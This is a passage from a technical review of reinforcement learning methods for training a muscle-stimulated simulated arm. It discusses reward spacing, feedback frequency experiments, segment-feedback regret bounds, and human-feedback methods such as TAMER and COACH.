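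The size of the zone reward matters because the algorithm changes the actor's weights in proportion to the TD error. If the zone reward contributes a tenth as much to the TD errors over a reach, it changes the weights about a tenth as much. At a spacing of 100, the zone reward is almost negligible next to the automated reward. A single zone reward of 0.1 equals the gain from moving the hand 3 cm closer to the target for one timestep, while the distance penalty at the start of a 79 cm reach is about 2.6 per timestep.

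Jagodnik and colleagues used the same pair of learning rates at every reward spacing, having chosen a pair that performed well on all the training sets they tried. Those rates could suit a reward of 0.1 at every timestep but be too low when the same reward comes a hundredth as often. A higher learning rate might compensate for the smaller total reward.

Experiment 1 has a similar problem. The same 50 timesteps in the zone would earn 5.0 from the zone reward but no more than 2 from the final score, assuming the stated magnitude of 1.0 means the score was not scaled. For the 2017 study, Jagodnik and colleagues multiplied the final score by 20, after preliminary experiments, so that it would substantially affect learning. This suggests that the weight of the score mattered a good deal.

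The spacing also affected when the program checked the hand. If the program counted from the start of each reach, a spacing of 35 put the checks at timesteps 35 and 70. A hand that settled at timestep 75 would then have earned nothing, but with a spacing of 50 it would have earned a reward at timestep 100. Spacings of 75 and 100 both allow one reward per reach, but a spacing of 75 gives the hand 25 fewer timesteps to get to the target. These timing differences could explain some of the scatter among the single runs.

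### Rewards that match the success measure

The comparison with the automated reward has a different weakness. The simulated trainer gives a positive score exactly when the reach counts as a dwell success. A positive score and a dwell success both require the hand to be in the zone at timestep 100 and to have stayed there continuously for at least 100 ms. The zone reward matches dwell success almost as closely, since the controller earns more of it by entering the zone and staying there.

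The automated reward gives no bonus for being inside the zone. If the hand comes to rest 2.5 cm from the target, just outside the zone, resting half a centimetre closer would turn the failure into a success. At a spacing of 1, this would add 0.1 per timestep in zone reward but improve the automated reward by only 0.017, a sixth as much. The automated reward therefore gives a controller little incentive to stop just inside the zone rather than just outside it.

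Thomas found larger mismatches on the same arm. In one test, the long head of the triceps received only 20% of the stimulation the PD controller requested. The arm then visibly overshot the target on some reaches, but the average automated reward per reach fell only from −0.18 to −0.19. In another test, each reach started from the previous target. The controllers learned to earn more automated reward, but their movements became less smooth and the hand oscillated more around the target. Thomas thought a human observer would probably consider the result worse.

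The controllers in Experiment 1 may have learned something from the automated reward even though their success rate stayed flat. They could have become better at keeping the distance and effort penalties low without getting the hand to settle inside the zone more often. The study doesn't report how much automated reward they collected, which would help show whether this happened.

The match between reward and measure may also explain the settling times. Each timestep in the zone earns another 0.1, so arriving 10 timesteps sooner is worth an extra 1.0. The final score is the same whether the hand settles at timestep 50 or timestep 90. It makes sense, then, that only the zone reward made reaches significantly faster in Experiment 1. (Over the 4,000 reaches of Experiment 4, adding the final score did come with faster reaches.)

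If the user wants the hand to settle on the target, it is still sensible to reward that directly, and Experiment 1 gives some evidence that doing so works better than a distance penalty. But this evidence is about what to reward, so it can't show that a reward works better because it resembles a person's or because it comes more often.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

A fairer test of frequency would keep the zone reward and give the controller the same total reward for the same reach, however far apart the rewards were. There are two obvious ways to do this, both imperfect.

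The program could accumulate the rewards and deliver them together. This keeps the total exact but delays most of the reward, so less of the credit reaches the earlier actions. It could instead make each reward larger, giving 0.2 at a spacing of 2 and 10 at a spacing of 100. The controller would then receive the full reward or none, depending on where the hand was when the program checked. A single reward of 10 could also cause a very large and possibly harmful change to the actor.

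Researchers would therefore need to tune the learning rates and the time constant separately for each spacing. Otherwise, the results might only show which spacing suited the original settings. Researchers would also need several runs at every spacing and some with no zone reward. Including the original fixed-size version for comparison would be useful too. If the drop between spacings of 1 and 2 disappeared once the total rewards were equal, reward size would be the likely cause.

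Thomas's Delayed Reward Test is the closest to this design because it gave the rewards from 20 timesteps as one sum, which kept the total the same. Learning was slower in that test, which suggests that frequency itself matters, but the test also reduced the number of updates, which the 2016 study did not. Thomas also showed only typical runs, not averages.

Thomas normally capped the TD error at 0.5 to keep learning stable, and a sum of 20 rewards could easily exceed that. The 2016 study doesn't report whether its program kept the cap. If it did, the controller didn't respond to the full size of the delayed reward. An unexpected final score of +2 would often have had the same effect as one of +1, and much of the detail in the five-level rule would have been lost.

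To compare different kinds of reward, as Experiment 1 does, researchers would also need a measure that doesn't match one of them better than the others. They could use ratings from people who had not trained the controllers, or the straightness of the hand's path, which none of the four schemes rewards directly. Jagodnik and colleagues reported straighter paths but gave no statistical test for them.

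Hindsight experience replay, like more frequent checks, can get more out of a sparse reward. Crowder, Abreu and Kirsch, in *Hindsight Experience Replay Improves Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train a controller for a similar simulated arm, with two joints and six actuators. The method reuses failed attempts by treating the place where the hand ended up as the target. A reach that earned nothing then becomes an example of how to get to that place. This is easy with a zone reward, because the program can recalculate it for any target. A person's score is harder to reuse, because the person judged the reach against the real target and might have scored it quite differently against another.

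## When more frequent feedback helps: other experiments and theory

In the 2016 arm experiments, less frequent rewards also meant less reward in total, which makes the two effects hard to tell apart. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, avoided that problem by keeping the reward unchanged and varying how often a simulated teacher corrected the learner. Frequent correction gave some of their controllers a large early advantage and badly delayed others. In theory, extra judgements can help enormously when each is a yes or a no, but hardly at all when each is an exact total.

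### Undoing mistakes on simulated robot arms

Harnack and colleagues trained controllers for five simulated arms. Two were versions of the arm of NAO, a small humanoid robot, with two or four movable joints. The other three were versions of a larger KUKA industrial arm with two, four or seven movable joints. At each step, the controller could turn every joint by up to 18°. It received a reward of 1 for bringing the end of the arm into the target zone and 0 otherwise. The learning method was an actor-critic, as in the arm studies, but the simulation included only the arm's geometry, not muscles or momentum.

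The teacher is a program that checks each action with a fixed probability, which Harnack and colleagues varied from 0 to 0.99. If a checked action moved the end of the arm further from the target, the learner undoes it and tries another. They compare the program to a person who takes breaks from teaching. They didn't have it check every action because an arm sometimes has to move away from a target to reach it, and constant correction could trap the arm.

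This feedback only changes which positions the arm visits during training. It is not a reward, because the learner loses nothing when the feedback undoes an action and gains nothing extra when an action passes the check. The experiment therefore isolates frequency better than the 2016 study did, but it tests how often to steer a learner, and the best rate for that may differ from the best rate for rewarding one. Undoing an action also has no direct equivalent on a stimulated arm, because a muscle that has contracted has already set the limb moving.

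The researchers trained 20 controllers at each of 11 checking rates, then tested them without a teacher. They compared the lowest failure rate each group had reached by the time the fastest group first got down to a given level. The table shows the difference from uncorrected controllers in percentage points, so a negative number means fewer missed targets. "Early" is when the fastest group first got down to missing 50% of targets (10% for the two-joint NAO arm). "Best" compares the lowest failure rates at any point in training. A dash means no significant difference.

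| Arm | Stage | 20% checked | 50% checked | 99% checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAO, 2 joints | Early | −18 | −21 | −20 |
| NAO, 2 joints | Best | – | −4 | −4 |
| NAO, 4 joints | Early | – | −34 | −50 |
| NAO, 4 joints | Best | – | – | +3 |
| KUKA, 2 joints | Early | – | – | +11 |
| KUKA, 2 joints | Best | −5 | −4 | −4 |
| KUKA, 4 joints | Early | −20 | −26 | +23 |
| KUKA, 4 joints | Best | – | – | +2 |
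| KUKA, 7 joints | Early | −32 | −28 | +21 |
| KUKA, 7 joints | Best | −4 | −7 | −2 |

Near-constant checking was the best choice early on for the four-joint NAO arm and the worst for all three KUKA arms. The number of joints doesn't predict whether early feedback helps, since the two-joint KUKA arm gained nothing from it while the two-joint NAO arm gained from any amount.

The delay was longest on the seven-joint arm. When the fastest group missed only 10% of targets, the miss rate of the controllers checked 99% of the time was 81 percentage points higher than that of the uncorrected ones. They later caught up and ended slightly ahead of the uncorrected controllers, but by less than the controllers checked half the time.

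The researchers tuned the learning settings for uncorrected controllers and used the same settings at every correction rate, which may have disadvantaged the heavily corrected ones. They made 280 comparisons, of which about 14 would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance, so isolated small differences deserve little weight. All differences of 20 points or more passed the 0.001 threshold.

### Why the same rate can help one arm and delay another

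Harnack and colleagues suspect that heavy correction makes the training task too easy. A controller that takes back nearly every wrong move seldom visits the positions that follow one. When it reaches those positions in the test, without a teacher, it has had little practice recovering from them.

They checked this idea by running untrained controllers at each rate with learning switched off, and dividing the failure rate by that of uncorrected controllers. A ratio of 0.8 means correction alone removes a fifth of the failures. The best early checking rates varied widely between arms, from about 20% to 80%, but all gave ratios between about 0.78 and 0.95. Rates that made the task much easier than that tended to do harm. The ratio would be a useful guide because anyone can measure it before training. However, the researchers found the range from the same five tasks it is meant to explain, and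 used a different failure level for some of them, so it needs to be tested on new tasks.

Differences between tasks and stages may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. According to Harnack and colleagues, Stahlhut and colleagues (2015) found that correcting mistakes did not measurably change learning speed in simple tasks but began to help as tasks got harder. More frequent correction also made results more consistent across training runs and compensated for badly chosen learning settings. Millán-Arias and colleagues (2020) found that too much feedback could delay the start of learning, and recommended an intermediate rate. Bignold and colleagues (2021) thought that the small gains from very frequent feedback were not worth the effort.

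Each of these findings also appears in the table or in the learning curves behind it. Very frequent feedback delayed learning on all three KUKA arms, and intermediate rates did best for most of training on the seven-joint arm. On the two-joint NAO arm, the highest rates eventually produced perfect scores, but moderate rates did almost as well. Harnack and colleagues conclude that no single frequency is best and that the rate should change as the controller improves.

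Controllers for the two-joint KUKA arm trained with a feedback rate that changed over time. They had no feedback until epoch 14 (an epoch is one pass through all the training targets), then had half their actions checked, and from epoch 18 had 99% checked. Performance dipped at each switch, but over the whole of training these controllers did better than those with a fixed rate. The schedule fits what the fixed-rate runs had already shown about this arm, so the result shows that a changing rate can work, but not how to choose one in advance.

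The proposed rule of thumb is to raise the feedback rate late in training, which is awkward for a human teacher, who is likely to be tired by then. The rule also fails on the four-joint NAO arm, where the highest rates gave the worst final results.

### When the teacher judges only some actions

A teacher may also never judge some actions. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, simulated a teacher with one preferred action in every state. The program gives +1 for that action and −1 for any other, and adds a tenth of this number directly to the actor's preference for the judged action. The critic never receives the feedback, so it does not count as reward here either.

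They tested the method on a maze and on a task in which a robot picks up objects and puts them in the correct zone. The robot learned from feedback alone in some runs, and in others also from an ordinary reward function that gave a bonus for finishing the task and a small penalty for each step. The table shows how many steps it took for 99% of the successful sessions to learn the task, with the number of failed sessions out of 1,000 in brackets.

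| Share of actions judged | Sorting, feedback only | Sorting, with reward | Maze, feedback only | Maze, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 503 | 503 | 393 | 393 |
| 90% | 3,492 (784) | 1,012 (58) | 11,000 | 605 |
| 70% | None learned | 1,243 (231) | 16,000 (414) | 9,904 |
| 50% | None learned | 1,413 (574) | None learned | 14,000 |
| 10% | None learned | 2,227 (758) | None learned | 24,000 |
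| 0% | None learned | 2,476 (716) | None learned | 25,000 |

With complete feedback, the reward function made no difference. Feedback arrives immediately after every action, while the effect of a reward at the goal spreads back to earlier states one visit at a time. But when the robot learned from feedback alone, losing a tenth of it made most sorting sessions fail.

That is surprisingly fragile. If feedback had been missing at random moments, as in the maze experiments of Arakawa and colleagues, the teacher would eventually have judged every action, and learning would have slowed but not stopped. The failures make more sense if the same state-action pairs went unjudged every time. When a state's best action and one of its wrong actions both go unjudged, the robot can't use the feedback to choose between them. If omissions are independent, losing 10% of the feedback causes this problem in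 about 5% of states when there are eight actions, as in sorting, and about 3% when there are four, as in the maze.

The reward function fills those gaps, and with it every maze session succeeded at every level of feedback. Many sorting sessions still missed the strict standard of four steps, but they reached a five-step solution. Sessions were still slower with less feedback. With 70% of actions judged, the maze took 25 times as many steps as with complete feedback. Najar and colleagues recovered most of the lost speed by adding instructions, which are gestures that stand for an action and whose meaning the robot learns as it trains. With 30% of actions judged, instructions reduced the number of steps for the maze from about 19,000 to 429.

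This supports adding a trainer's score to an automated reward, as both arm studies do. The support is indirect, because Najar and colleagues' teacher judges single actions and, in these runs, never makes a mistake. A score for a whole reach gives much less information about which action was good.

### Learning from reaches that missed

Crowder and colleagues also kept the reward the same, but changed how much the controller could learn from it. On their simulated arm, the controller receives 1 when the hand reaches the target zone. At every timestep, it also loses 0.1 plus a penalty for effort. Neither penalty depends on the direction in which the hand is moving, so only the rare reward of 1 guides the controller towards the target.

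A controller that begins with random stimulation rarely receives a reward. Hindsight experience replay addresses this by relabelling failed reaches as successful reaches to a different target. The program stores past timesteps and trains the controller on random samples of them. For each reach, it takes four shorter stretches of the movement and gives each a new target, chosen from positions the arm reached later in the same movement. After training on enough relabelled stretches, the controller can interpolate to targets it has never reached.

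Crowder and colleagues trained 32 controllers under each condition for about 33 minutes of simulated movement. With relabelling, the typical controller hit almost 100% of targets within the one-second limit, compared with about 10% without it. This held for two learning algorithms, and whether the muscles were all at full strength or all at half strength. Weak muscles only lengthened the training, from about 20 minutes to 25 to 30 minutes.

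The controllers without relabelling had not finished learning when training stopped, so 10% may understate what they could eventually do. But in the final test of 100 reaches, only 52% of them hit at least one target, compared with 95% of the controllers with relabelling.

The few relabelled controllers that failed mostly held the arm still near the limit of its joints. The size of the effort penalty helps explain this. Fully stimulating three muscles incurs a penalty of about 0.42 per timestep, four times the penalty for letting time pass, so a controller that learns to save effort before it learns to reach may never start moving.

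Success rates in the two lines of work are hard to compare. Crowder and colleagues compare their result with the earlier arm studies, where controllers reached about 90% of targets within two seconds. They describe their target zone, which has a radius of 7.5 cm, as matching those studies, but the earlier zone had a radius of only 2.25 cm, on an arm with 30 cm segments. The relabelled controllers managed 5 cm targets without further training but did poorly on targets smaller than 2.5 cm.

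Still, the experiment weakens the case that the human-like source of the rewards mattered in 2016. Its reward came from a formula not designed to imitate a person, yet the arm learned to reach from scratch, whereas the 2016 controllers began as copies of a working one. Results with the same sparse reward also differed greatly depending on whether the program relabelled failures, so how an algorithm uses a sparse reward can evidently matter a great deal, whatever its source.

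It is not a direct test, because Crowder and colleagues did not train any controllers on human-like scores. They also used newer learning algorithms and weakened all the muscles equally instead of only the flexors.

### Why yes-or-no judgements favour short segments

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) works out how much it would help if a person who watches each attempt afterwards judged it in several clips instead of as a whole. The paper divides an episode of H steps into m equal segments and gives the learner one judgement per segment, so m = 1 is an end-of-episode score and m = H is a judgement at every step. The learner observes every state and action, and the true reward for a step lies between −r_max and r_max. The paper measures performance by regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with acting optimally from the start.

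In the yes-or-no version, the chance of a yes depends on x, the total reward in the segment:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the logistic curve. At x = 0 the chance is 50% and the curve is steepest, with a slope of 0.25. As x grows, the curve flattens towards 100%, so a good segment gets almost the same answers as a slightly better one.

If one policy earns a reward of 1 per step and another earns 0.95, their totals over a 20-step episode are 20 and 19. A judge who answers once per episode would say "no" to the better policy about twice in a billion episodes and to the worse one about six times. If the judge instead answers at every step, the two policies get a "yes" 73.1% and 72.1% of the time. Establishing a gap of one percentage point takes many thousands of judgements, but each episode then supplies 20.

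The number of judgements needed to tell two policies apart is inversely proportional to the slope of the curve, and regret grows with the square root of that number. Far from zero the slope is close to e^(−x), and the largest possible x is H × r_max / m. The bounds on regret therefore contain the factor

exp(H × r_max / 2m)

Here is that factor for H = 20 and r_max = 1.

| Segments (m) | Steps per segment | Largest total per segment | Slope of the curve there | exp(H × r_max / 2m) |
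|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.000000002 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0.00005 | 148 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.018 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few cuts. Du and colleagues proved an upper bound with this factor for their algorithm and a lower bound with nearly the same factor for every algorithm, so in the worst case no method can avoid the penalty for long segments.

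The lower bound also contains √m, because a shorter segment leaves a smaller difference for the judge to notice. This matters if the trainer will give only a fixed number of judgements, so that more segments per episode means fewer episodes. If the lower bound is a fair guide to actual learning, the average loss per episode is then proportional to m × exp(H × r_max / 2m). In the example, this is about 22,000 for one segment, 297 for two, 37 for five, 27 for ten and 33 for twenty. Five judgements per episode would be far better than one, but beyond about ten the trainer would do better to judge new episodes than to divide each one further.

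These figures describe the worst case, and the lower bound applies only after a very large number of episodes. That number contains the factor exp(H × r_max / m), which is about 485 million for a single segment in the example. In practice, a learner with a single segment may learn almost nothing for as long as anyone would be willing to keep judging it.

Du and colleagues also ran their algorithms on a small problem with nine states, five actions, 100 steps per episode and an r_max of 0.5. Over 30,000 episodes, regret fell rapidly as the number of segments rose. The predicted factor falls from about 70 billion at one segment to 3.5 at 20. Measured regret could not vary nearly that much, because it cannot exceed the total reward available.

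The exponential penalty depends on the judge having a fixed standard. Someone who says yes to every decent reach soon stops giving useful information, as in the first row of the table. Someone who judges whether each reach was better than the last few would keep the answers close to evenly split between yes and no, where the curve is steep. One judgement per reach might then be much less wasteful than the formula implies.

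### Why the number of segments hardly matters for exact totals

The result is different when the judge reports the total reward in each segment. Du and colleagues allow for random noise in each step's reward, which the judge's total includes. They found that the best achievable regret grows with √(H × K), where K is the number of episodes, and depends on m only through logarithmic terms.

The noise explains most of this. If each of 20 steps adds noise with a variance of 1, a single total for the episode has a noise variance of 20. If the judge reports all 20 rewards separately and the learner adds them up, the sum has the same noise variance. The separate reports do show where in the episode the reward came from, but the learner is maximizing the total, which is measured equally precisely either way. This doesn't hold for yes-or-no answers, because their randomness doesn't shrink when the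 segment gets shorter.

The learner still has to work out which actions earned the total. It does this by comparing episodes, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from enough receipts that list the items but give only the total price. The learner therefore needs a record of the states and actions in each episode. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, cite a 2026 proof by Zhuo and colleagues that when the learner sees only the total, worst-case regret grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

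The experiment on totals was small, with three states, five actions and 1,000 episodes, because the algorithm is slow to compute. Regret stayed almost level as the number of segments rose, dipping slightly at the high end.

The steep drop between reward spacings of 1 and 2 in the 2016 study may still be real. When that program skipped a timestep, it discarded the reward instead of adding it to the next one, so wider spacing removed information that a total would have kept. The algorithms also differ. Du and colleagues' learner estimates the reward for every combination of state and action, then uses those estimates to plan a whole episode. The arm controller makes no such estimates. It assigns a late score mainly to the last few timesteps, and would do so even if the score were a perfect total. The theory therefore suggests that some of the harm from infrequent rewards comes from the learning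 method and might disappear with a better one.

A five-level rating falls between the two cases. It carries more information than a yes or no, but once most reaches get the top score of +2, it no longer separates good reaches from excellent ones. Neither set of bounds covers such ratings.

### Larger problems and unequal segments

Du and colleagues' analysis treats each state-action pair as a separate entry in a table, which is unworkable for an arm whose joint angles vary continuously. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues, a group that includes Du, extended the analysis to linear function approximation. Each state-action pair has d known features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights, so the learner can apply what it learns about one position to similar ones.

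The same contrast holds after this change. For yes-or-no judgements, the factor exp(H × r_max / 2m) appears in both the upper and lower bounds, now with exactly the same exponent. For totals, the best regret grows with d × √(H × K), which again does not depend on m. When the learner also has to discover how its actions change the state, the upper bounds gain extra terms, but these grow only polynomially, and the exponential factor remains.

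Liu and colleagues also asked whether it helps to choose the cuts after seeing the episode, for example by giving a long dull stretch a single judgement and dividing up the interesting part. Under their analysis, equal segments are best, because a segment's contribution to the bound rises exponentially with its length, so lengthening one segment increases the bound more than shortening the others reduces it. With H = 20 and r_max = 1, two segments of 10 steps contribute a factor of about 210, while segments of 15 and 5 steps contribute about 1,800. The researchers leave open whether a different algorithm could benefit from unequal cuts. A person might, because a reach has natural phases, and it may be easier to judge the braking as a whole than to judge two arbitrary halves of it.

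In their simulations, with 30 states, six actions and 24 steps per episode, using more segments substantially reduced regret for yes-or-no judgements and changed it only slightly for totals. These results agree with the direction of the theory but barely test its exponential part, because the largest reward per step was 0.1 and the exponential factor therefore ranged only from 3.3 with one segment to 1.05 with 24. The theory also assumes a finite set of actions and linear dynamics, and a muscle-driven arm with six continuous stimulation levels satisfies neither.

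## Methods that model the human judgement

The arm controller adds each score to the reward once and then discards it. A program can instead keep the scores as examples of what the person likes, fit a model to them, and use the model's predictions when the person gives no score. Its designers have to decide whether to treat a score as a rating of what the learner has just done or as a sign of whether the learner is doing better than usual, because the two interpretations lead to different methods.

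### TAMER: predicting what the trainer will like

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treat a score as a judgement of recent behaviour. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), assumes that an attentive trainer already takes an action's consequences into account when scoring it. If so, the program only has to allow for the trainer's reaction time and learn to predict the score for any action in any state, without tracing a reward back through a long history.

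At every timestep, the program does the following:

1. It collects any button presses since the previous timestep. If there were none, it leaves the model alone, because the trainer may have looked away or gone home.
2. It spreads each press over recent timesteps. A delay distribution gives the probability that a press refers to something that happened a certain time ago, and each timestep gets the share of probability that falls within it.
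3. It compares the press with the model's prediction for those timesteps and corrects the model.
4. It predicts the score for every available action in the current state and takes the action with the highest prediction.

In one test, trainers taught a simulated car to climb out of a valley by rocking back and forth. The car took a new action about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer's reaction delay was equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a trainer presses the button just as a timestep ends, that timestep gets no credit because it began less than 0.2 seconds earlier. The timestep before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

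The correction uses a blend of the credited timesteps. If fᵢ is a list of numbers describing the state and action at timestep i, and cᵢ is that timestep's credit, the blend is

F = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

and the model's weights w change by

α × (h − w·F) × F

where h is the press, w·F is the prediction and α is the learning rate. A press of +1 when the model predicted 0.4 leaves an error of 0.6, and the weights move to reduce it.

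TAMER usually needs no exploration noise, because when the trainer punishes an action, its predicted score falls until another action scores higher, and the learner tries that one instead.

Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris. By the third game, these agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while a conventional reinforcement learning agent that Knox and Stone built themselves cleared about 30 after hundreds of games. Methods that search directly for a good policy eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but learned nothing in at least the first 100 games. Nineteen people trained the car, and their agents beat a conventional one on average for the first five episodes, after which the conventional agent caught up. The agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the conventional one. Human scores therefore helped most at the start, when a person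 is also most likely to still be paying attention.

*Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, by Knox, Stone and Breazeal, applied the method to a wheeled robot called Nexi and widened the delay range to 0.2–0.8 seconds. Knox taught the robot five behaviours, including approaching an object and stopping at conversational distance from it. Teaching it to approach the object took 27 minutes of active training. Nearly all the failed sessions failed because the trainer misjudged what the robot was doing or sensing. For example, the robot took a moment to move visibly after each change of action, so the program could credit a reward to the wrong action. The researchers made every action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, long enough for the trainer to see it and respond.

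A stimulated arm has the same lag, but its controller can't hold one action for 1.5 seconds of a two-second reach. In the earlier example, the flexors brake too weakly at timestep 30 and the hand leaves the target at timestep 45. If an observer presses "bad" at timestep 60, assuming a delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds spreads the blame over timesteps 20 to 50, at about 3% each. That is much better than blaming the action at timestep 60, and the range happens to include the braking error. But the observer was reacting to the hand leaving the target, and can't see which muscle should have worked harder 15 timesteps earlier. TAMER's assumption that the trainer can judge each action directly looks weak here. Knox and Stone list tasks with delayed results as a problem for future work.

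Finding the action with the highest prediction is also harder when an action is a set of six continuous stimulation levels, because the program can't score every option. Knox and colleagues mention a 2012 extension by Vien and Ertel that uses an actor-critic to handle continuous actions.

### When a generous trainer makes it pay never to finish

TAMER ignores future scores, which amounts to a discount of zero. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that earlier methods for learning from people had also given unusually little weight to the future. Several used discounts between 0.7 and 0.9 per timestep, whereas designers who program the reward themselves rarely go below 0.9. Pilarski and colleagues used a higher discount, 0.99, for their prosthetic arm, but it made a decision every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only about 13%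 of its weight.

Knox and Stone attribute this pattern to trainers' habit of praising more than they punish. In an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 69.8% of rewards were positive, and 16 of 18 trainers gave mostly positive rewards even in the first quarter of the session, when the learner was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone checked 46 trainers from their own experiments. All but one gave more positive reward than negative, and the exception gave equal amounts. Eight of the 46 had Tetris agents that cleared fewer than ten lines a game.

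Suppose a robot is one step from its goal. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal, −0.5 for each step away, and a bonus of 5 for arriving. Finishing now earns 6 and ends the episode. The robot could instead step away and back forever, earning 0.5 for each round trip. The table compares the discounted totals.

| Discount per step | Finish now | Step away and back forever |
|---|---|---|
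| 0 | 6 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 6 | Unlimited |

At a discount factor of 0.99, looping forever without finishing is worth four times as much as finishing. Knox and Stone call such a loop a "positive circuit". The trainer gave sensible feedback, praising steps in the right direction, rebuking steps in the wrong one, and giving the most praise for arriving. The problem comes from treating those scores as rewards to be added up.

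They looked for these circuits in the car task, using 19 models fitted to the scores of earlier trainers. The learner had the worst possible performance under all 19 models with a discount of 1, and under 18 with a discount of 0.99. The learners that failed usually collected more predicted reward than the ones that reached the goal. However, those trainers had been teaching a learner with a discount of zero, and might have scored a far-sighted one differently.

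A second experiment removed that mismatch. Online volunteers trained a simulated robot to navigate a grid of 30 cells, with the discount set at one of five values during training. Success fell as the discount rose, and the difference between discounts of 0 and 1 was clear (p = 0.0006) although only 42 trainers remained after exclusions. For 35 of the 42, the trainer's scores contained at least one positive circuit. Trainers adapted to some extent, since most of those with a discount of 0.99 or 1 gave mostly negative rewards. One reported that the robot responded only to the punishment key.

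Ignoring the future avoids the circuits, but the trainer then has to teach the right action everywhere instead of just conveying the goal. Knox and Stone instead sent the robot back to the start when it reached the goal and let the stream of reward continue, so finishing no longer deprived it of future reward. Among 107 trainers, success was similar at every discount below 1. Far-sighted learners also seemed to learn the goal itself. Of the 19 successfully trained with a discount of 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from every tested cell off the usual path, and nine found another route when the researchers blocked the best one. With a discount of 0.9, only one of 14 did so, and with lower discounts none did.

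The solution worked less well when the program updated its predictions mainly for cells near the robot, as it would have to in a larger task. The robot then took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93. Knox and Stone again suspect the generous scores, because cells near the robot gather positive predictions while distant ones stay at zero, which makes familiar places look better than unexplored ones.

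### Why reaches of fixed length avoid this

Every reach in the arm studies lasts 100 timesteps, whatever the hand does, so the controller can't gain reward by prolonging a reach or lose it by arriving early. If a generous trainer adds one point to every score, the ranking of the reaches stays the same. In the robot's grid, an extra half point per step would have favoured long episodes over short ones.

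Generous scoring can still interfere with learning at the start of training. Until the critic has learned to predict high scores, a generous score for a mediocre reach produces a positive TD error and reinforces whatever noise was present.

The fixed length also wouldn't prevent the controller from repeating a rewarded movement within a reach. If someone praised the hand each time it approached the target and stayed silent when it moved away, swinging back and forth would earn more than settling on the target. A single score at the end removes that incentive as well. But everyday movements have no fixed length, so a controller that kept learning from its user at home would need another safeguard.

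### COACH: judging an action against current habits

The methods so far assume that the same action in the same state deserves the same score throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption by asking people to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing a patch of green. Participants heard that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

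Each dog followed a script. In the first two episodes, the bad dog walked through the green, the alright dog took a safe detour, and the good dog took the shortest safe route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the scores for that episode's first step, which was the same for all the dogs.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean score for the same step | Median |
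|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step when it improved on what the dog had done before and punished it otherwise. The bad group differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that human feedback therefore resembles an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

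A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the controller takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy, and V(s) is the expected total reward if it follows that policy from s onward.

Suppose weak braking on a reach is worth 1, moderate braking 2 and well-timed braking 4. While the controller almost always brakes weakly, moderate braking has an advantage of +1 and well-timed braking +3. Once the controller almost always brakes at the right time, those advantages fall to −2 and 0. A trainer who scores by advantage praises moderate braking at first, when it is better than the controller's usual braking, and punishes it later, when it is worse. The trainer also gradually stops praising well-timed braking as the controller masters it. If a program treated these scores as fixed rewards, the zeros could lead it to assign no value to well-timed braking.

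The dog study supports the general idea better than the exact formula. A dog that takes the detour for the third time is doing what it usually does, so the advantage should be close to zero. Its mean score was −18.3, lower than that of the good dog, whose behaviour had got worse. Perhaps participants became impatient with a dog that was not improving, or compared it with the ideal route. The positive result for the bad dog was also fairly weak (one-sided p < 0.05), with many scores on either side of zero.

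If scores are advantages, a controller can use them without a critic. In an actor-critic, the TD error is an estimate of the advantage, and the program needs the critic only to calculate it. COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans") puts the person's score f in its place:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and ∇π is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise that probability most. Praise makes the action more likely and a rebuke makes it less likely. The equivalent for the arm would be to replace δ with f in the actor's update. COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve, provided the trainer's scores really are advantages. A trainer can only estimate these, because nobody can observe the full policy.

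For live training, COACH pairs each score with the action taken a fixed time earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace for the actor, which the arm controller lacks. MacGlashan and colleagues used this version on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. For scores of +1 and −1, they used a trace that lost half its strength in about 0.45 seconds. For a score of +4, they used one that took nearly four minutes to lose half its strength, so the trainer could praise a whole sequence of actions at once. A score given at the end of a reach would need a trace that decays at a rate between these two.

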